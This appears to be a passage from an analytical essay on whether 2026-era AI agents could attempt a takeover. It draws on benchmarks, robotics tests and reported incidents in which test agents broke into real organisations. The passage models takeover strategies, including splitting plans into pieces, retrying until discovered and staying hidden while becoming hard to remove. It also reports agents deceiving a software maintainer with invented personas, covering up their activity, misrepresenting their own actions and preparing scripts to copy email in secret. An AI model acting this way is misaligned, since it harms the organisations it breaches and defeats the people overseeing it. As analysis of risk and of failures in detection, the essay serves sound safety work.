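Few public experiments have left an AI agent in charge of something for weeks. The best known is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. It also went through what The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing.

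The second phase went much better. Claudius had newer models and better tools, including software for keeping customer records, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London and gained a second machine in San Francisco. But employees could still manipulate the agent, and it ran into legal trouble again.

Project Vend is evidence that long unsupervised work is not a fixed barrier. Some of the improvement came from existing software tools, so an agent with access to them might compensate for a poor memory without a better model. But a shop can recover from mistakes more easily than a takeover attempt could. If Claudius sells a tungsten cube at a loss, it can raise the price the next day, and the customers who tricked it don't want to close the shop. Its remaining weaknesses were in dealing with people who wanted something from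 it, and these would matter far more in a takeover attempt than pricing errors.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that month that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so some of those tasks might have failed without human help.

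A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate had been constant, doubling task length should have cut success from 46% to about 21%. The slower decline fits Ord's revised view, although the researchers chose which tasks to delegate and may have kept the least suitable long ones for themselves. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

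The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes are particularly dangerous to a plan that involves no people, because the agent would continue as if the step had succeeded.

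Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for current models are 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than his Google figure.

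Part of that gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times people who are new to the work, while company data reflect experts who know it well. Naam notes that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which still leaves a factor of three or four. His figures also look worse because they are for 80% success rather than 50%. If OpenAI's two October success rates lie on a Weibull curve, and we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about ten minutes, which means the agents complete some fairly long tasks but also fail a surprising number of short ones.

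A takeover attempt would probably resemble this messy work more than METR's tidy tasks. The company data may be too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent following its own plan would not have to guess what somebody else wanted. It would lose some of that advantage when it delegated a step, because the other agent would have to interpret its instructions.

The results are weaker still where success depends on deciding what is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), describe two case studies in which agents did the engineering but the original authors rejected both results. In a similar test in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them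 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In all of these cases the agents could finish the work but people judged the results inadequate, and a system working in secret would not have those people to consult.

METR has also tested whether agents make good use of a bigger budget. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that amount. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

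Six models each started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but called this very uncertain because it relied on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. The contest was also at a late stage, with most of the easy improvements already made. Still, the pattern matches what METR had seen elsewhere, with agents doing better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones. If the pattern also holds for strategy, a system could not make up for a poor plan just by using more time and computing power.

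### One long task or many short ones

How much unreliability over long tasks would limit an early takeover attempt depends on whether the plan can be split into short pieces. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

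Suppose a system splits a 160-hour plan into ten 16-hour pieces and has an independent 50% chance of completing each. With one try at each piece, the plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time, so splitting alone doesn't help. But if checks reveal which pieces have failed, and the system can try each piece up to five times, the plan's chance of success rises to 73%.

That calculation assumes that a failed piece might work on a later try. But GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks near its horizon however often it tried. If a third of the pieces were likewise impossible for the system, a plan with ten randomly chosen pieces would succeed at most 1.7% of the time. The system could also retry only until someone noticed. Suppose each failed try had a 10% chance of discovery, and discovery ended the plan. If the system could otherwise keep trying, and each try at a piece had a 50% chance of success, it would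 complete all ten pieces 39% of the time. With a 2% chance of discovery, it would complete them 82% of the time.

Much of the early work in Cotra's scenario can be divided into separate attempts whose results are quick to check. A system looking for a security flaw can test thousands of possibilities independently and can tell at once whether it has gained access. The same is true of much AI research, where an experiment returns a score. Agents already do such work in parallel. If failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, a 50% success rate is enough at these stages, because more computing power allows more attempts.

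Staying hidden is different because the system has to succeed continuously. It gets no clear signal that the last week went well, and it can't discard a bad week and start again. In the later stages, the system would have to gain influence over an organisation and keep that influence as people changed their plans. This looks like METR's debugging example, except that the system would also have opponents.

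An AI's speed could leave people less time to notice a takeover attempt. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent that worked through the night might finish a month of human work in a few days. But it can't speed up the parts of a plan that depend on people's schedules, such as waiting for a company to train its next model, and these are the longest parts in Cotra's scenario.

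Poor reliability is therefore unlikely to stop a current system from gaining a foothold, and much more likely to stop it from turning that foothold into lasting control. Even then, it matters only if the system itself has to carry out long tasks that leave little room for error. Cotra's first agents could stay inactive until better models arrived, which would give them few chances to expose themselves or make another irreparable mistake. But while inactive, they couldn't respond if the company changed its security or moved its computers.

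## Physical work and dependence on people

A group of hidden AI agents could not stop an engineer from unplugging the computers they ran on. AI systems depend on machines that people own, power and repair, and the models of 2026 are bad at physical work.

This weakness could defeat an early attempt at two points. A system might need physical ability to gain control, for example to seize or guard a building. Even if it gained control without that ability, it could lose control once people stopped cooperating, because someone has to run the power stations and replace broken parts.

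How much physical skill it would need depends on where its control comes from.

| Source of control | Physical skill needed to gain control | Physical skill needed to keep control if people stop cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Computers alone, such as access to networks and bank accounts | Almost none | A great deal, because people can disconnect the machines |
| People and institutions that already hold physical power, such as an army | Almost none, as long as they act on the system's advice or orders | Little if enough of them stay loyal, a great deal if nearly all refuse |
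| The system's own robots, factories and power supply | A great deal | A great deal |

Poor physical skill would hinder an AI system's attempt to gain control only if the system needed its own machines. A 2026 model would be worse at building a robot army than at any other plan for gaining control.

Working through institutions avoids this problem. Human rulers stay in power because soldiers, officials and technicians keep doing their jobs, and an AI system in a similar position would need persuasion, money or threats more than physical skill. Cotra's route to takeover through an AI company ends in this kind of control. Control through computers alone is easier to lose. A system that had hacked banks and power companies could do enormous harm, but their staff could still switch equipment off by hand.

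### How well AI models control robots

The broadest independent test of general-purpose models, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave eight AI agents control of 47 kinds of simulated robot, from single arms to humanoids. An agent could steer the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a separate model to control it. The full exam has 1,156 tasks, such as untying a knot or turning the page of a book with a robot hand, and the main results cover 456 hard ones.

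In the standard version, an agent could perceive its surroundings only through the robot's sensors and usually could not start again after a mistake. GPT-6 Astra completed 33.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 25.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 24.1%. None of the other five agents completed more than 10.1%. These figures understate the agents' overall abilities because Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they judged easy or that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

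Of the tasks, 391 also had an easier version, with complete information about the simulated world and unlimited fresh starts. Astra solved 77% of these tasks with that help and 30% without it. The fresh starts helped more than the information, but a real robot can't start over after a mistake such as dropping a glass.

The agents also struggled to keep up with events. In the standard version, the simulated world stopped while an agent was thinking. When Wang and colleagues let the world keep running on 54 tasks, Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17, Gemini's from 15 to 5 and Opus's from 10 to 4. Agents may be able to get around slow reactions by training a separate model to control the robot. The only agents that won a simulated football task had done this, which they did when they had the computing power and software for it. Their skill at AI research substituted for the physical skill they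 lacked.

Longer tasks give agents more chances to fail, but these agents often failed too early for length to matter, usually at the first stage. In a household task that involved carrying in groceries, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the fourth stage before its robot fell over while carrying the milk.

Robotics researchers mostly use more specialised models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. These models do badly on unfamiliar tasks. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several on tasks that require common sense, without training them on those tasks first, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Models with different designs also tended to fail in the same ways, so a system that could choose among them would gain little.

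Training a robot on a particular job helps a lot. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9% on six real-robot tasks after training on demonstrations of each task. For the tests, the researchers changed the position of objects, the lighting or the background. *LM-X* (2026) reports 73.5% on seven other real-robot tasks, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for π0.5, both established models.

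Both papers tested their authors' own models, and the figures don't carry over well from one test to another. For example, π0.5 scored 36.4% in one paper and about 66% in the other. *X2Real* (2026) notes that laboratories have few robots to test on and that differences in equipment make results hard to reproduce.

Success also depends on what changes between training and use. *World Pilot* (2026) found that three rival models lost 25 to 50 percentage points on a real robot arm when the objects or their positions were unfamiliar. Robot models usually handle new lighting and backgrounds better than new camera angles and starting positions, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), so two of the three changes in the *WLA³* test were the easier kind. A factory can keep objects and cameras in the same place. Repair, which a system without human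 help would need most, is much less predictable because machines break in many different ways.

The supply of robots is also small. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an edited debate, Cotra and Lee agree that manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Cotra adds that these robots are not very useful yet, so the number doing real work is presumably much lower.

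### Project Fetch

A system might take over robots that people had built, but it would first have to work out how to operate them. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model helps with this. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with little experience of robots spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude.

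The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest method after reading wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. With only two teams and one day, the experiment was too small to measure Claude's advantage precisely.

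At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot without human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

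The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot into position behind the ball to knock it back, but controlled the movement too poorly to succeed. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had written a program that worked.

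Opus 4.7's large improvements were mainly on programming tasks. Connecting to unfamiliar hardware now seems unlikely to be a weak link, at least for a commercial robot with public documentation. Fast, precise movement is more likely to be one, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested also struggled with it.

### Using people as hands

An AI system could also use people to do its physical work. If it could teach any willing stranger to do a technician's job competently, its own poor physical skills would hardly matter.

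Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then worked without human guidance on a set of biology tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means very little.

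The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have raised the chance of success, made no difference or slightly lowered it, but it probably didn't triple it.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the sequence. At the lower rate they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

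The trial also used models from mid-2025, which already had plenty of knowledge that they could put into words. According to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on work done entirely on a computer.

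One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work takes practice, which text can't provide. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' AI conversations and notebooks and found a second cause. The models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no manual skill, and some participants who seemed to have failed because of poor technique had been following a plan that could not have worked. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so better models may help novices more even if they don't teach manual skills any better.

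Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Internal studies by the UK's AISI had a more worrying result, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This doesn't contradict the trial, in which some novices also succeeded, because the trial measured how many more succeeded because of AI.

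The trial may also underestimate what a system could do with people it directed closely. Participants decided when to ask for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models often could not see what was going wrong. A system that watched through a worker's camera and gave continuous instructions might do better. A system with enough money could also hire professionals, so the novices' failure offers little protection against it, although professionals are more likely to understand what they are helping with.

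Some laboratories need fewer people to run experiments. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which a model designed experiments for an automated laboratory to carry out. The partners say they ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, but other scientists had not yet reviewed these results. People still set the questions and the constraints. An AI system that misused a laboratory like this would not need its own robot, but it would need to get the company's permission or deceive its staff.

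### Chips, electricity and repair

However a system gained control, it would still run on chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and cooling. Parts fail, and somebody has to replace them. Making new chips requires miners to extract quartz, factories to turn it into thin slices of silicon, and complicated machines to etch circuits into them. Each of these industries depends on others for power, transport and spare parts.

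If people everywhere stopped work at once, a data centre would stop running when its electricity supply and backup ran out. Broken parts would reduce its capacity more slowly. A shortage of new chips would matter last, because the existing ones could keep working for years. An AI system that lost people's cooperation would therefore have to secure electricity almost immediately, but it might have years to learn to make chips.

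Knowledge may be as hard to replace as labour. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error. Neither would help an early takeover attempt much, because companies have not finished the training and a system that had just lost its power supply would have no time to experiment.

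### When AI systems could sustain themselves

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She considers this plausible within five to ten years and, in the debate with Lee, says it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

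Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, especially the hands, and expects them to wear out too quickly. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread far more slowly than their early performance suggested. Results from *Embodied First Exam* somewhat favour Cotra, because Astra did much better with the same simulated robots when it had more information and more tries, although a simulation can't test how long a real robot's joints last.

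A rough calculation shows why durability matters. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. If the robots never wore out, there would be 10 million by the end of the tenth year. If each lasted only a week, there would not be 10 million working at once until the seventeenth year, when factories would be making over 600 million a year. In this example, the poor durability Lee points to would delay self-sufficiency by seven years, even if nothing else went wrong.

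Ten million might also be too few. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though nobody seems to have counted. She would like researchers to track that number, because a takeover becomes much easier if it falls to a few thousand, whom a system might coerce or win over. Lee doubts it could fall that far as long as robots still leave some jobs to people, because those jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

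People directed by AI could fill many of these jobs before robots can. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this will happen before factories become fully autonomous, because it requires better thinking from AI but no new machines. Lee agrees that an AI model could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

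### If people do not know they have lost control

People might never refuse to help the system, because they might not know that they had lost control. Power companies and repair technicians would then go on supplying everything it needed, like the engineers who unknowingly help the hidden group in Cotra's scenario. On this view, being poor at physical work would not stop even an early takeover attempt, provided the system stayed hidden or looked like a useful service.

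This is a good reply to the claim that an AI system must build its own power stations before it can take over. But the system would have to keep people from discovering the truth for as long as it depended on them. Cotra estimates that self-sufficiency would take ten years, and Lee estimates 50. If people had a 1% chance of discovering the truth each month, the system would have a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 0.2% chance of staying hidden for 50. If the monthly chance were 0.1%, those figures would be 89% and 55%.

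However, the AI might keep control even after people discovered what it had done. People also need electricity, and they may come to rely on AI for hospitals, water and defence, so they could decide that switching the system off would do too much harm. A technician who objected alone would probably lose the job to someone who didn't. Refusal works only if many people refuse together, and a system with influence over their employers or their news could make that harder.

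People could also reverse hidden control if they discovered it early enough. To keep control, the system would have to stay hidden while making itself too disruptive to remove. Compensating for its physical weakness in this way would require stealth and judgement against opponents, two of the areas where METR found agents weak.

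## Judgement against opponents, and what the incidents of 2026 show

METR found in exercises that agents are weak at stealth and at judgement against opponents. During 2026, agents under test also acted against real companies and people, although nobody had intended them to. As far as anyone knows, none of these incidents was a takeover attempt, but they are the best available evidence of what happens when agents meet people who can fight back.

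### How an opponent changes a task

When people notice an attack, they change their passwords, search for other intruders and warn their colleagues. Each failure therefore makes the next attempt harder, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same however often a model gets it wrong.

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding on the first try. Against a target that never changes, ten independent tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the attacker's chances on the next try, ten tries give only a 49% chance, and a thousand would give hardly any more. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why running many copies helps much less against an opponent than on a fixed problem.

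An attacker also gets little feedback, since suspicious defenders may keep quiet, and a single mistake can end the whole attempt.

But defenders can respond only if they notice something wrong. People who don't know they are under attack learn nothing from the attacker's failures, so for the attacker they are much like a fixed problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' cybersecurity skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. But according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn more about the automated scorer that they expected to check their work.

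The agents got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Its automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, which had gone on over a weekend. Staff then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model the attacker's agents had used.

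OpenAI took longer to detect suspicious activity on its own systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the breach to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection to 19 July, six days after the breach ended.

OpenAI may have missed an earlier chance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents looking for weaknesses in their test environment, and that OpenAI took this for part of the test and carried on. It also alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. No court has tested these claims, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had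 published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

The agents' cooperation surprised Cotra as much as the scale did. Some joint projects required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something, a sacrifice that human groups often struggle to get anyone to make. Agents pressed one another to do this, and several volunteers ended their runs early as a result.

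The agents showed much worse judgement about their opponents. They spent days preparing to deceive a check that did not exist, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra's account does not suggest that they wanted power over anyone. But her investigation covered only 7–13 July, and agents had misrepresented some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and fairly obvious trials. She could not rule out that they had done more.

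### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, agents being tested in Britain tried to deceive people directly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

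In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Elsewhere, a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only on an isolated system.

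This incident is the clearest test of an agent against someone who responded, and the agent lost. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI had beaten champion debaters, but the people it persuaded had no particular reason to distrust it. Software maintainers, by contrast, know that strangers sometimes send them malicious code, and they can take their time deciding. One refusal is weak evidence, because another maintainer might have been tired or in a hurry. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier behind them.

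The agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. That explains only part of what happened, since agents in other runs had everything they needed and still did the same. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably, needed such instructions.

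Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, must have included such actions, compared with one of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The difference may be less meaningful than it looks, because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents picked up what an earlier one had left behind.

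The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security alert led staff to look at what the agents were doing, and the staff stopped every run within an hour.

### Three organisations that Claude models breached

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It found that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

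The models' task was to find a secret piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products.

| Model | What it achieved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | It realised in each run that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason |
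| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | The package registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 tried several times to raise money for something it treated as necessary, failed each time, and then found a free alternative. This small example of substitution supports the view that lacking one ability need not stop a persistent agent.

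But its judgement was strange. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When real security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors. An agent this confused about who is real would be bad at predicting how people would react to a plan, but this one still harmed people.

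The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The models had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The incidents show that agents can break into poorly defended systems, but they provide very little evidence of how agents would do against an opponent, because nobody at these organisations was resisting.

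Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case. Hindustan Times reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information, after trying and failing to abort.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the breach among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly learned of it about two months after it happened. Whatever the agents' aim, a system preparing for something worse could have used those two months.

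Similar delays followed other incidents. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders sometimes disclosed incidents before OpenAI did, as when Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

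On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident that had happened a few weeks earlier. After a reset of its context, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no email went out. Of these incidents, this one looks the most like spying, but OpenAI, quoted in Hindustan Times, suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. OpenAI says it is uncertain about this. Because the agent didn't run the scripts, the case doesn't show whether anyone would have caught it.

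One of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September may be harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". That sounds like a bid for independence, but models often produce dramatic language, and one phrase is weak evidence of a lasting aim.

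There is no agreed count of such events. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in all, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. These counts differ so much because they cover different things. The rise since March is small enough that extra publicity after the Hugging Face attack could explain it.

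### Late detection is a weakness of the defenders

How long an agent goes unnoticed depends on both the agent and the people watching it. The table shows how long the organisation running the agents took to learn what they had done.

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Up to 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack | About 8 days from the start of the breach |
| Medicare portal | About 2 months |
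| Earliest of Anthropic's three cases | About 3 months |

The agents' skill at hiding doesn't explain these differences. Mythos 5 caused most of AISI's incidents and one of Anthropic's. AISI's staff found its activity within days because an alert led them to look, whereas Anthropic found the package incident only when it reviewed old records. In most cases, the agents weren't trying to hide from people. A company that takes three months to notice such an agent would presumably take longer if the agent were hiding.

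Delays also determine how many incidents remain undiscovered at any moment. If incidents occur at a steady rate r, and people take an average time d to discover each one, the average number still undiscovered is

N = r × d

If one incident happens each week and each takes 12 weeks to discover, about 12 are undiscovered at any time. If discovery takes three days, the average is less than one. A company could therefore reduce the number of undiscovered incidents by a factor of 28 by looking for them sooner, without making its models safer.

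Some of the causes are easy to fix. Anthropic says that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Other causes are harder to fix. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards against misuse blocked its requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The attacking agents ran without any such limits. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

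Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security at the developers alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, more depends on the defences of the targets, which so far have ranged from a company with AI-assisted monitoring to organisations with weak passwords.

An early attempt by the same system might therefore fail against one company and succeed for months against another. The outcome depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a model is too weak to take over only if it would fail against even the least attentive defenders it was likely to meet. An AI trying to keep control of a whole society would also face attentive defenders, but one that needed only a foothold could look for it where defenders were inattentive.

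Defenders did learn from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's cases within two days. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. But the California complaint alleges that OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models for only five days after another escape in September.

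### Whether "rogue" is the right word

A simpler explanation for the behavior of these agents, which newspapers have generally called rogue, is that they were only trying very hard to complete their tasks. Anthropic saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI likewise called its agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

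The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the details mostly support them. Anthropic had given its models false information about where they were, and AISI had switched off safeguards and had not stated the limits. All the July incidents are unauthorised actions in the sense used here, but most fit the definition of a rogue deployment poorly, because people had started the agents deliberately and knew they were running.

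The simple explanation, that the agents were just trying hard to complete their tasks, works less well for the sacrifices at OpenAI, where agents gave up their own scores to help others. These agents may have been adopting a goal they shared with the group, or following a habit of helpfulness from their training. Neither amounts to a desire for power, and the shared goal was still to pass the exam, since all the agents were taking the same kind. But the sacrifices do show that agents can come to work for one another in ways their instructions did not mention.

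The agents' motive made little difference to the people whose systems they entered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the events "significant loss of control", though he attributes the Hugging Face attack entirely to the exam. His description is fair if loss of control means that people could not reliably direct or stop the agents for a time, which is close to the definition Hindustan Times attributes to a United Nations scientific panel. The events would not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

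The incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt for powerful models, though Pinsent Masons reports that a few commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had noticed anything, and OpenAI is now defending a lawsuit over it.

### What each side can claim

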